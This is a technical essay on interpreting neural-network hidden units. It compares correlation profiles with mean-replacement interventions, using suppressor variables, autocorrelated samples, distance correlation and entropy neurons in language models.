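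The factorization method of May 2018 did better than the April method on the planted test in one respect. It put units from different layers into the same group if they served the same planted network, whereas the April method grouped each layer separately. This line of work continued after the correlation paper. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2020) published the factorization method in a journal, as *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks Based on Non-negative Task Matrix Decomposition*, more than a year after Watanabe had switched to correlations.

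### What a unit borrows from its neighbours

To compare the two measures exactly, suppose again that the output is a weighted sum of the activities in the last hidden layer, $y = b + \sum_j w_j h_j$. Substituting this into the covariance of unit $k$ with the output gives

$$\text{cov}(h_k, y) = w_k\,\text{var}(h_k) + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\text{cov}(h_j, h_k)$$

The first term is the unit's own contribution. It has the same sign as the unit's weight and is zero if the weight is zero. The remaining terms come from other units that vary with unit $k$, and they would contribute to the covariance even if unit $k$ had no connection to the output.

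The same equation links correlations to mean replacement. Write $m_j = w_j\,\text{sd}(h_j)$, where sd is the standard deviation. The absolute value of $m_j$ is the effect of holding unit $j$ at its average. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r(h_k, y) = \frac{1}{\text{sd}(y)}\Big(m_k + \sum_{j\neq k} m_j\, r(h_j, h_k)\Big)$$

A unit's correlation with the output therefore combines the effects of all units in the layer, each weighted by how closely it varies with the unit in question. If the units were uncorrelated with one another, only $m_k$ would remain, and the correlation would give the sign and relative size of the unit's effect. But hidden units all compute their activities from the same inputs, so we should expect many of them to be correlated.

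In Watanabe's networks the output also passes through a sigmoid, so the equation is exact for the weighted sum that enters the sigmoid but only a guide to the final score. The equation also holds for earlier layers in a linear network if $w_j$ is the unit's total effect along all paths to the output.

In the three-unit example, $h_1 = s + n$, $h_2 = n$ and $h_3 = s + 0.5e$, where $s$, $n$ and $e$ are independent with variance 1. The output is $y = h_1 - h_2 = s$.

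| Unit | Own contribution | Borrowed | Covariance with $y$ | Correlation with $y$ | Change in $y$ under mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| $h_2$ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

Holding $h_1$ at its average of zero changes the output from $s$ to $-n$. The difference is $s + n$, which has a root-mean-square of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Holding $h_2$ at its average changes the output from $s$ to $s + n$, a difference of $n$. Holding $h_3$ at its average does not change the output.

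The two measures rank the units in nearly opposite orders. Unit $h_3$ has the highest correlation but no effect, while $h_2$ has no correlation but a substantial effect. This matters for shrinking the network, which Watanabe and colleagues proposed as a use for their measure of May 2018. Deleting the unit with the smallest effect, $h_3$, leaves the output unchanged. Deleting the unit with the smallest correlation, $h_2$, lowers the output's correlation with the signal $s$ from 1 to 0.71.

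Statisticians call a variable like $h_2$ a suppressor. It contains no information about the signal, but the network uses it to cancel the noise in $h_1$. Its own contribution of −1 exactly offsets the 1 it gets through its correlation with $h_1$. A variable unrelated to the signal can still help us infer it. If we know only that $h_1 = 3$, we can't tell whether the signal or the noise is high. If we then learn that $n = 3$, we know that $s = 0$. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias. The signal and noise are independent, but both affect $h_1$ (the collider), so fixing $h_1$ makes each informative about the other.

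The output doesn't depend on $h_3$, even though $h_3$ carries the signal with less noise than $h_1$ does. A unit that the output does depend on can still have only a small effect if its activity barely varies and its weight is ordinary, yet its correlation may be close to 1.

### The sign can be wrong

Watanabe used correlations for their sign, but even the sign can differ from that of the effect of changing a unit, and a penalty on the weights makes it differ in a predictable way.

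Suppose a network has only the first two units, and its weights minimize the sum of the mean squared error in predicting $s$ and a penalty, $0.2\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. Watanabe's training used a penalty of this kind. The best weights are $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = -0.7$, so the output is $0.8s + 0.1n$. The penalty keeps these weights from cancelling the noise completely, and the remaining $0.1n$ gives $h_2$ a correlation of +0.12 with the output. But raising $h_2$ by 1 while holding $h_1$ fixed lowers the output by 0.7.

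Any small positive penalty has this result in the two-unit network, since some noise always remains. The correlation is weak here, so a careful reader might have ignored its sign, but it is stronger when the cancellation is less complete. If the weights were 1 and −0.5, $h_2$ would have a correlation of 0.45 with an output that it lowers.

### Why holding two units can do less than holding one

A group's effect isn't the sum or the average of its members' effects. Holding $h_1$ at its average changes the output by 1.41, and holding $h_2$ at its average changes it by 1, but holding both at their averages changes it by only 1, which is less than the effect of holding $h_1$ alone.

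The reason is that $h_2$ corrects $h_1$. When we hold only $h_1$ at its average, $h_2$ goes on subtracting noise that is no longer there. The output loses the signal and gains noise, which makes it wrong in two ways. When we hold both, the output simply stays at zero, and only the signal is lost. In general, the squared effect of holding a group $C$ at its average is

$$\sum_{k\in C} m_k^2 + \sum_{k\neq l} m_k m_l\, r(h_k, h_l)$$

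where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs in the group. For $h_1$ and $h_2$ this gives $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$. Units that work against each other reduce the sum, and units that vary together and push the output the same way increase it.

The joint effect is the more sensible measure of what $h_1$ and $h_2$ do, because together they supply the output with $s$, and the joint effect equals the standard deviation of $s$. But a researcher can see this only after putting the two units in one group. Ward's method, applied to the correlation profiles, instead grouped $h_1$ with the bystander $h_3$ and left the suppressor $h_2$ by itself. Holding $h_1$ and $h_3$ at their averages changes the output by 1.41, all of it due to $h_1$. The output needs both groups, and $h_3$ contributes nothing to it, but a researcher who read the centroids would conclude that the group of $h_1$ and $h_3$ produces the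 output and that $h_2$ has nothing to do with it.

### Months that a group need not use

The input half of a profile has the same weakness. If a unit's activity is a weighted sum of inputs, its covariance with one input includes that input's own contribution and the contributions of other inputs correlated with it. A unit that receives only one month's price can therefore be highly correlated with prices for the same month in other years.

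A unit can correlate strongly with inputs that don't affect it, because those inputs correlate with ones that do. In a simple model of a seasonal price, a yearly cosine wave accounts for 80 per cent of the price's variance, and noise that is independent from month to month accounts for the rest. The correlation between prices $L$ months apart is then $0.8\cos(2\pi L/12)$. Suppose a unit copies the price from six months ago and receives no other input.

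| Price from how many months ago | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the unit | −0.69 | 0 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Effect of mean replacement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effects are in standard deviations of the price. The row of correlations closely resembles Watanabe's description of Cluster 13, with its contrast between opposite seasons. One connection is enough to produce this alternating pattern, and if taro, radish and carrot share a season, the pattern would appear for all three. The real Cluster 13 may use many of these months, but we can't tell from its profile. The same doubt applies to Cluster 2, which correlates about equally with nearly every month. A slow drift in prices over the decades would make prices in all 36 months similar, so a unit that used any one month would correlate with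 the rest.

The papers that used mean replacement on the same price series report groups that depend on scattered months, whereas the correlation profiles show regular waves. In April 2018, Watanabe and colleagues found a group that mainly predicted radish prices from radish prices one and 23 months earlier and carrot prices one month earlier. In May, they found a group that predicted radish prices from radish prices one and 23 months earlier and taro prices 14 and 25 months earlier, and another that used carrot prices from one, 21 and 36 months earlier. One would expect this difference if the networks used prices from a few months and prices from the other months were correlated with them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the April network had a stronger weight penalty than the one in the correlation paper, and the groups were formed differently.

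It casts doubt on Watanabe's view that correlations captured the inputs in more detail because they have signs. Some of the extra detail may instead come from the vegetable prices themselves, and any unit that follows the season would show it.

Mean replacement also has trouble with correlated inputs. When several months carry almost the same information, a penalty on absolute weights tends to leave only a few of them in use, and which ones remain can depend on chance variation in the data or the starting weights. So "23 months" may be true of one trained network but not the next. If a network does rely on several similar months, replacing them one at a time understates that reliance. For example, if a unit averages three monthly prices that correlate at 0.8 with each other, replacing any one of them changes the unit by 0.33 standard deviations, but replacing all three changes it by 0.93.

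### The case for reading correlations

Brain researchers had earlier faced the reverse problem. They drew conclusions from weights when those conclusions required correlations. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) discusses models that estimate a mental state from many measurement channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often assumed that the channels with large weights recorded the mental state. The paper's simplest counterexample is the pair $h_1$ and $h_2$. One channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, the other records only the heartbeat, and the best model subtracts the second from the first. It gives both channels equally large weights, though the second contains none of the signal.

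In their next example, two classes have different averages in the first channel and the same average in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

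Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the channels, from an activation pattern, which states how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise at once, and its weights don't reveal which of these a given channel is for. Their main theorem converts one into the other. If $W$ holds the filters, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the extracted signals, the patterns are

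$$A = \Sigma_x W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

With a single extracted signal, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the model's output. If the hidden units are the channels and $y$ is the extracted signal, this gives the covariance equation above. The output half of Watanabe's profile is therefore an activation pattern with a different scaling, although Watanabe arrived at it independently and doesn't cite this literature.

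The first difference is that Haufe and colleagues generally prefer covariances to correlations, because more noise in a channel also lowers its correlation. In the three-unit example, $h_1$ and $h_3$ contain the signal at the same strength and have the same covariance with the output, but their correlations are 0.71 and 0.89. Haufe and colleagues accept correlations when large disturbances in a few channels would dominate the covariances. The second difference is that the factor $\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$ adjusts for outputs that vary together, while Watanabe's profiles don't. If the predictions for taro and carrot rise and fall together, a group that carries information only about carrot will correlate with both. In the digit network, this adjustment wouldn't be well defined for perfect scores, because the ten scores would add up to 1.08 on every image.

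Simulations and recordings provide evidence that patterns recover a signal's location. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10 per cent of the data and a distractor 60 per cent. The patterns matched the true layout of the signal, whereas most of the filters had an additional patch of large weights that reflected the distractor. They also extracted five rhythms from the electrical activity of a resting person's brain. A single source in the brain could account for each pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the correlations for the filters were only 0.27 to 0.56. Haufe and colleagues also report that filters often change considerably even within one session with one subject, while patterns stay much the same.

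The practice has become common in brain imaging. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* reports how each connection between brain regions covaries with the predicted score, on the grounds that the model's weights can't be interpreted directly.

But the argument applies only partly to hidden units. A brain researcher's weights belong to a model fitted to the recordings. The brain doesn't use them, so they are poor evidence about the brain. The weights from hidden units to an output, however, are part of the network under study and determine its output. Haufe and colleagues note that when experimenters control brain activity and measure its effect on behaviour, the model has to explain the behaviour, and the recordings play a different role. The same applies when someone can set a hidden unit to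 any value. For a linear output, the weights then correctly describe how activity produces the output.

### Suppressors in explanation methods

The dispute returned in machine learning over the question of which input features an explanation should call important. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of explanation methods do with a suppressor. The class $z$ is 1 or −1, with equal probability. The first feature is $z$ plus noise, the second is only noise, and the noise in the two has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier has weights

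$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights to a total length of 1. With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, one of the settings they illustrate, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The feature without information has the slightly larger one.

They required that a feature count as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Most of the methods violate this requirement. Gradients, SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features), LIME (which fits a simple model around one example) and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that would alter the decision) all assign some importance to the suppressor. So does permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures the loss in accuracy. Covariance patterns assign it exactly zero, as do a few other methods that use the joint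 distribution of the data. The suppressor's covariance with the output is zero because its own part, $-\alpha c s_1 s_2$, cancels the borrowed part, $+\alpha c s_1 s_2$.

Mean replacement also fails the requirement. Wilming and colleagues analyse removing a feature by setting its weight to zero, and find that doing this to the suppressor raises the squared error by $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$. This equals the square of the change in the output from holding the suppressor at its average. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same weakness in many popular methods, but notes that how much suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ greatly between fields.

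The requirement makes sense because people who hear that a feature is important tend to assume that it is related to the thing predicted. A doctor who learns that a model relies on a measurement may look for a link between that measurement and the disease, but no link exists if the measurement is a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing such a feature in the real world can have no effect on the target, even if the feature appears in the model's counterfactual explanations.

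The feature can still affect the model. Wilming and colleagues write that a counterfactual explanation might lead someone to conclude, erroneously, that the suppressor has a causal influence on the classifier's decision. Calling that conclusion erroneous goes too far. The suppressor has no influence on the true class, but its weight in the classifier is −0.71, so changing it while holding the other feature fixed can reverse the decision. An importance of zero would mislead an engineer who needs to know what happens when the sensor that measures the suppressor breaks.

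Much of the disagreement comes from explanations having different purposes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes this argument about two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features. The conditional version follows the statistical relations between the features, the interventional version breaks them by intervening, and the paper argues that neither is right in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because using the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because intervening means evaluating a model on combinations of values that never occur in the data.

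Their objection also applies to mean replacement. Replacing the price from 12 months ago with its long-run average, while leaving the high prices of a bad harvest in the months on either side, creates a price history unlike any the network has been given. The network's output for this history may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones. Changing hidden units raises a similar problem, because an experimenter can easily create a combination of activities that no input would produce. Correlations avoid this problem because they are calculated only from activities that real inputs have produced.

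I think correlations are the right measure of what information a group of hidden units carries, while weights or interventions are the right measure of how the network uses that information. Watanabe asks whether raising a unit's activity raises or lowers an output, which is a question about how the network uses the information.

### Keeping both the sign and the intervention

The sign can be found without giving up interventions. The simplest signed effect is the gradient $\partial y_j/\partial h_k$, the rate at which the output changes as the hidden unit's activity increases, with the other units in the layer held fixed. For a linear output, the gradient is the weight. In the three-unit example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0. Multiplying each by the standard deviation of its unit gives 1.41, −1 and 0, which are the mean-replacement effects with their signs restored.

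With a sigmoid output, the gradient changes from image to image and can understate a unit's effect when the network is confident. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a score of 0.99. A unit that strongly supports "6" will therefore seem to have hardly any effect on the output for the images that the network recognizes best. Taking the gradient of the weighted sum that enters the sigmoid avoids this problem, as does changing the unit's value by a larger amount.

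Mean replacement itself can also provide a sign. It already yields $y_j - z_j$, the amount by which a unit's departure from its average moved the output on each sample. Instead of squaring these changes and averaging them, one can fit a line through them against the unit's activity:

$$\beta_{kj} = \frac{\sum_n \big(y_j^{(n)} - z_j^{(n)}\big)\big(h_k^{(n)} - \bar h_k\big)}{\sum_n \big(h_k^{(n)} - \bar h_k\big)^2}$$

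The slope $\beta_{kj}$ is the signed change in the output per unit of activity. For a linear output it equals $w_k$, and for other networks it is a weighted average over the data. Computing the slope takes no more runs of the network than the April method. The root-mean-square change is still worth reporting with the slope, because a unit that raises a score on half the images and lowers it on the other half can have a large effect but a slope of zero.

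Recent work on larger networks does use signed interventions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) sets a unit's activity to zero and combines the resulting changes in accuracy and loss into a score, which is positive if the unit improves the network's predictions. A positive suppression score in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* also means that the unit helps. These measures don't replace a list of signed effects on each output, because a unit that always raises the score for "6" would help on images of a 6 and hurt on images of a 7.

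*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares the activities of hidden units in image classifiers with their contributions to the output, and finds a gap like the one in the three-unit example. In deeper layers of a vision transformer (a type of image network), the activities represented the class better, but the components that drove the classification were less and less likely to be the most active ones. In late layers, the most active features had an inhibitory effect, though a profile based on activity alone would have suggested that they carried the answer.

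A group has no single activity to raise, so measuring its signed effect requires deciding how to change its units. If one unit raises the score for "6" and another lowers it, "raising the group" could mean several things. One option is to move each unit in the direction that sign alignment gave it. Another is to hold each unit at its average activity and report the average signed change in each score, separately for images of each digit. If the score for "6" falls on images of a 6, the group was supporting that answer there, regardless of which units were high or low.

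## What does a near-zero correlation show?

Watanabe concluded from three average correlations below 0.2 in absolute value that Cluster 12 does not significantly affect the food-price predictions. Such conclusions are unsafe because an output can depend on a unit with which it has no correlation. Suppressors are an example. Researchers therefore can't rely on correlation profiles to find parts of a network that they can ignore or delete. A correlation near zero can also arise in several other ways, some of which could apply to Cluster 12.

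A hidden unit's activity depends only on the inputs, so if the activity varies, at least one input must be responsible. Small correlations with every input therefore can't mean that no input plays a role. In Cluster 3, which contains Cluster 12, no input correlation reaches 0.3 in absolute value, yet all the variation in the units' activity comes from the 108 prices.

### Curved and joint dependence

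Suppose an input $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the output is $y = x^2$. When $x$ is 1, both quantities are above their averages, which adds to the correlation. When $x$ is −1, the output is just as high but the input is below its average, which subtracts the same amount. The correlation is therefore 0, although $x$ determines $y$ completely.

Two inputs can also matter only in combination. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $y = x_1x_2$. The output is 1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ. Knowing $x_1$ alone doesn't help predict $y$, so their correlation is 0, and the same is true of $x_2$. This is the XOR pattern, and Ward's method failed to group the variables of a dataset that contained it.

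Other measures of association detect some of these cases. Rank correlation replaces each value by its position in the sorted list before computing the correlation, so it detects curves that always rise or always fall. If $x$ follows the standard normal distribution and $y = x^9$, a few extreme values dominate $y$, so the Pearson correlation is only 0.16, but the rank correlation is 1. Rank correlation doesn't help with $y = x^2$, because that curve falls and then rises.

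Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced a measure with the same property that is closer in form to an ordinary correlation. For every two samples $k$ and $l$, take the distance $a_{kl}$ between their $x$ values and the distance $b_{kl}$ between their $y$ values. Then subtract the row and column averages and add back the overall average:

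$$A_{kl} = a_{kl} - \bar a_{k\cdot} - \bar a_{\cdot l} + \bar a_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Doing the same for $b_{kl}$ gives $B_{kl}$. The squared distance covariance is the average product of the two, and dividing by the corresponding values for $x$ and $y$ alone gives the squared distance correlation:

$$V^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{V^2(x,y)}{\sqrt{V^2(x,x)\,V^2(y,y)}}$$

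For $y = x^2$ with the three values above, $V^2(x,y)$ is 8/81, $V^2(x,x)$ is 40/81 and $V^2(y,y)$ is 16/81. This gives $R^2 = 8/\sqrt{640}$, so the distance correlation is 0.56.

Distance correlation also works for several variables at once, so we can compute it between the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ and $y$.

| Quantities compared | Pearson | Rank | Mutual information | Distance correlation | Change in $y$ under mean replacement |
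|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $x^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.92 bits | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(x_1, x_2)$ and $x_1x_2$ | – | – | 1 bit | 0.53 | 1 |

No measure of association between $x_1$ alone and $y$ can detect the joint dependence, because $x_1$ and $y$ are independent. A researcher has to test the right inputs together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The digit network has 19,110 pairs of pixels. Mean replacement detects the dependence even when it changes one input at a time, because $x_2$ keeps its value while $x_1$ changes.

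In simulations, Székely and colleagues found that a test based on distance covariance was better than competing tests at detecting dependence that doesn't steadily rise or fall. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) reports the same advantage over tests based on ranks. But in a finite sample, the distance correlation of two independent quantities is usually a little above zero. *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris, 2025) compares two ways to tell whether a small value reflects real dependence or chance. One recomputes the measure many times with the samples shuffled, and the other uses an approximate formula.

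Switching to distance correlation would also lose the sign, which was Watanabe's reason for using correlations. A relation such as $y = x^2$ has no single sign. None of these measures separates a unit's own contribution from association that arises through other units. The bystander $h_3$ would still score highly, and the suppressor $h_2$ would still score zero, since it is independent of the output.

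Curved and joint dependence can explain only some of the small output correlations in Watanabe's networks. In these networks, raising the activity of a unit in the last hidden layer, with the other units fixed, always moves a given output score in the same direction. If such a unit has a nonzero weight to an output and varies independently of the other units in its layer, its correlation with that output can't be zero. This doesn't apply to units in earlier layers or to the input pixels and prices, because later layers can bend or combine their signals.

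### Averages that hide their members

The values for Cluster 12 are averages over its units, and an average can be near zero when its members are not. The simplest example is a network that computes the absolute value of a standard normal input $x$ with two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 = |x|$$

The first unit is active when $x$ is positive and the second when $x$ is negative. Their profiles are (0.86 | 0.52) and (−0.86 | 0.52), where the bar again separates input from output. The plain average is (0 | 0.52), which wrongly suggests that the pair is unrelated to the input.

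Sign alignment moves the error from the input correlation to the output correlation. The cosine similarity of the two profiles is −0.47, so Watanabe's algorithm flips one of them. If it flips the second, that profile becomes (0.86 | −0.52) and the average becomes (0.86 | 0). The pair then seems to follow the input without affecting the output, although it produces the whole output. If we hold both units at their average activations, $y$ no longer varies.

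The same cancellation can occur with sigmoid units, and a long list of inputs makes it more likely. For example, two units in the food-price network might respond to opposite seasons but both raise all three predictions. Suppose one has a correlation of 0.2 with every price, the other has −0.2, and both have correlations of 0.6 with every prediction. (Real correlations would vary from price to price, but the arithmetic would be similar.) The 108 input entries contribute −4.32 to the dot product of the profiles, and the three output entries contribute only 1.08. The total is negative because of the inputs, so the alignment flips one profile. The units then have the same correlation with every price but opposite correlations, 0.6 and −0.6, with every prediction.

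Ward's method may then merge them. The squared distance between their aligned profiles is 4.32, the same as between two units whose output correlations are identical but whose correlations with each price differ by 0.2. The merged group's average output correlations are all zero. The average absolute correlation would still be 0.6, so reporting it beside the centroid would reveal the problem.

A group's average correlation can be small even when its members' correlations don't cancel out. If an output is the sum of 30 independent units that contribute equally, each unit has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, with the output. The group's average is also 0.18, below the level at which Watanabe dismissed Cluster 12, yet these units account for the whole output. Averaging can also hide one important unit among unimportant ones. If one member of a group has a correlation of 0.9 and the other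 nine have 0.05, the average is 0.135.

### Pixels and units that never vary

Some pixels near the edge of an image may be blank in every example, so their correlation with any unit is undefined. Anyone who draws a group's input correlations as a picture still has to give these pixels some colour, and the colour for zero is a convenient choice. Székely and colleagues likewise define distance correlation as 0 when either quantity is constant.

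If the entry for a blank pixel is zero in every profile, it doesn't affect the grouping, because it adds nothing to the distance between any two profiles. But the picture is misleading, because the pixel looks as if the researcher had measured its relation to the group and found none, when the data contain no evidence either way. The network may have a large weight on that pixel and react strongly to the first image with a mark there. Watanabe's penalty makes this less likely. A constant pixel does nothing that the unpenalized bias can't do, so training tends to shrink the pixel's weight.

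If a hidden unit never varies, its whole profile is undefined. Setting every entry to zero would still leave the cosine similarity undefined, because the profile would have length zero. Like the nearly constant signal in Yavuz's experiment, such a unit may still affect later layers even if mean replacement doesn't reveal it.

### How far chance can move a correlation

The correlations exactly describe the 270 samples on which Watanabe trained the food-price network, but sampling error matters when we use them to draw conclusions about other months. *Assessing time series correlation significance* gives the usual rule for $n$ independent samples of two unrelated quantities. After a transformation that hardly changes small correlations, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is 0.014 for 5,000 samples and 0.06 for 270.

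Correlations below 0.2 therefore mean different things in Watanabe's two experiments. In the digit network, a unit's correlation of 0.1 would be seven standard errors from zero, so it would be small but almost certainly not due to chance. Cluster 17, whose output correlations are also all below 0.2, could have a weak but statistically well-supported association with several digits.

The monthly prices are less informative than the same number of independent prices would be. If carrots are expensive in May, they are probably expensive in June too. This autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a delayed copy of itself, reduces the effective number of samples and makes the usual standard error wrong. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) discusses the problem in brain scans, where successive measurements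 are also similar.

A simple correction uses the correlation of each series with itself one step later. *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* applies it to weather data. If these correlations are $r_1$ and $r_2$, then $n$ samples are worth about

$$N = n\,\frac{1 - r_1r_2}{1 + r_1r_2}$$

independent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that both the activity of a unit and the predicted price have a month-to-month autocorrelation of 0.9. Then 270 consecutive months are worth about 28 independent samples, and the standard error rises from 0.06 to about 0.19. If the samples were every second month instead, the autocorrelation between neighbouring samples would be 0.81. They would be worth about 56 independent ones, with an error of 0.13.

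With an error of 0.19, a cut-off of 0.2 does little to separate units that have a real association from units that don't. A unit with no real association would exceed it about three times in ten, and a unit with a true correlation of 0.3 would fall below it about as often. Averaging over the units of a cluster may not help much, since their correlations all come from the same 270 months and their errors tend to be correlated.

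Seasons make matters worse, because their effect doesn't fade with the delay. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a more general formula. If $\rho_a(k)$ and $\rho_b(k)$ are the autocorrelations of the two series at a delay of $k$ steps, the variance of their correlation is

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\rho_a(s-t)\,\rho_b(s-t)$$

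Without autocorrelation, $\sigma_r^2$ is $1/n$. In the seasonal price model from the comparison with mean replacement, a yearly wave accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. Two such series whose peaks fall at unrelated times of year have $\sigma_r^2 \approx 0.32$, or a standard error of 0.57, however many years of data we collect. Their correlation depends mainly on the time between their peaks, and it is zero when the peaks are three months apart, although both series follow the same yearly cycle.

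### Effects that pass through normalization

Large language models contain units that have almost no direct effect on any particular output but still change the result. As a language model processes a text, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers. An operation called LayerNorm then subtracts the list's average from each number and divides by the list's standard deviation. A matrix of weights, the unembedding, turns the rescaled list into scores called logits, one for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

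*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a few units in the last layer that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. These units have unusually large outgoing weights, but they write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers, and about a dozen of its 768 directions are like this. Writing in these directions barely changes any logit directly, but it increases the list's length as a vector, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. This moves all the logits closer together and makes the model less confident without changing its most likely answer.

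A simplified example shows how this affects a correlation. Suppose that the list has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, that normalization divides both by $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, and that the logits for answers A and B are 2 and −2 times the normalized $u$. Let $u$ be 3 or −3 with equal probability, and let $v$ independently be 0 or 4. If $u$ is 3, the probability of A is 0.98 when $v$ is 0 and 0.92 when $v$ is 4. If $u$ is −3, the same is true of B. Averaged over the two values of $u$, the probability of A is 0.5 whatever $v$ is, so $v$ has a correlation of exactly zero with both outputs, even though it alone determines how confident the network is.

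Stolfo and colleagues didn't compute correlations, so their experiments don't show how often this happens in real models. They measured how much the model's error changed when they held a unit at its average, first normally and then with the LayerNorm divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen units, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases freezing the divisor removed most of the effect. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to seven billion weights.

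*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later confirmed that entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, using versions of GPT-2 in which a fixed scaling replaced LayerNorm, followed by some further training. Holding any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average increased the error in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Further training with LayerNorm in place also weakened these neurons' effect, but only removing LayerNorm eliminated it.

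Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*Context Copying Modulation*, 2025) found that the same kind of unit can also change which answer a model gives. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. When they held twelve entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at their average values, the model copied the falsehood more often. It switched to copying on 2.5 per cent of the prompts to which it had originally given neither the true nor the false answer, compared with 0.3 per cent for random sets of twelve units. The effect is clear but small, and in two of the other models, Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, it stood out less from the effect of random sets.

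The training that turns language models into assistants is known to change their confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after this training and concludes that entropy neurons can't account for the change, since they were largely the same units with very similar weights. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the same units with the same outgoing weights could still have different activities.

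Watanabe's networks have no normalization step, so this route can't explain Cluster 12, but it matters when applying correlation profiles to language models.

### Signals that take up little variance

A network can also compute a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for only a small share of the variation in its hidden units. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The networks had to return an easy answer, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. By the end of training, they got both right on every new example.

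Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy answer explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in the activities of the last hidden layer's units, and the hard answer only about 5 per cent. For a single unit, the share of variance that one yes-or-no answer explains is the square of the unit's correlation with that answer, so shares of 50 and 5 per cent correspond to correlations of about 0.71 and 0.22. A typical unit's correlation with the hard answer would therefore be close to Watanabe's cut-off, although the network computes both answers equally well.

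Most units responded to the easy answer. Even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a clustering method might therefore put them in the same group as units that carry only the easy signal. A small network shows how the hard signal could then vanish from a centroid. Let $e$ and $q$ be the easy and hard answers, independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Two units compute

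$$h_1 = e + 0.2q, \qquad h_2 = e - 0.2q$$

and the output for the hard answer is $2.5\,(h_1 - h_2) = q$. The units have correlations of 0.98 with $e$, and of 0.20 and −0.20 with the output. Their profiles are very similar, so Ward's method would readily merge them, and the group's average correlation with the output would be zero. Yet the two units together produce this output without error.

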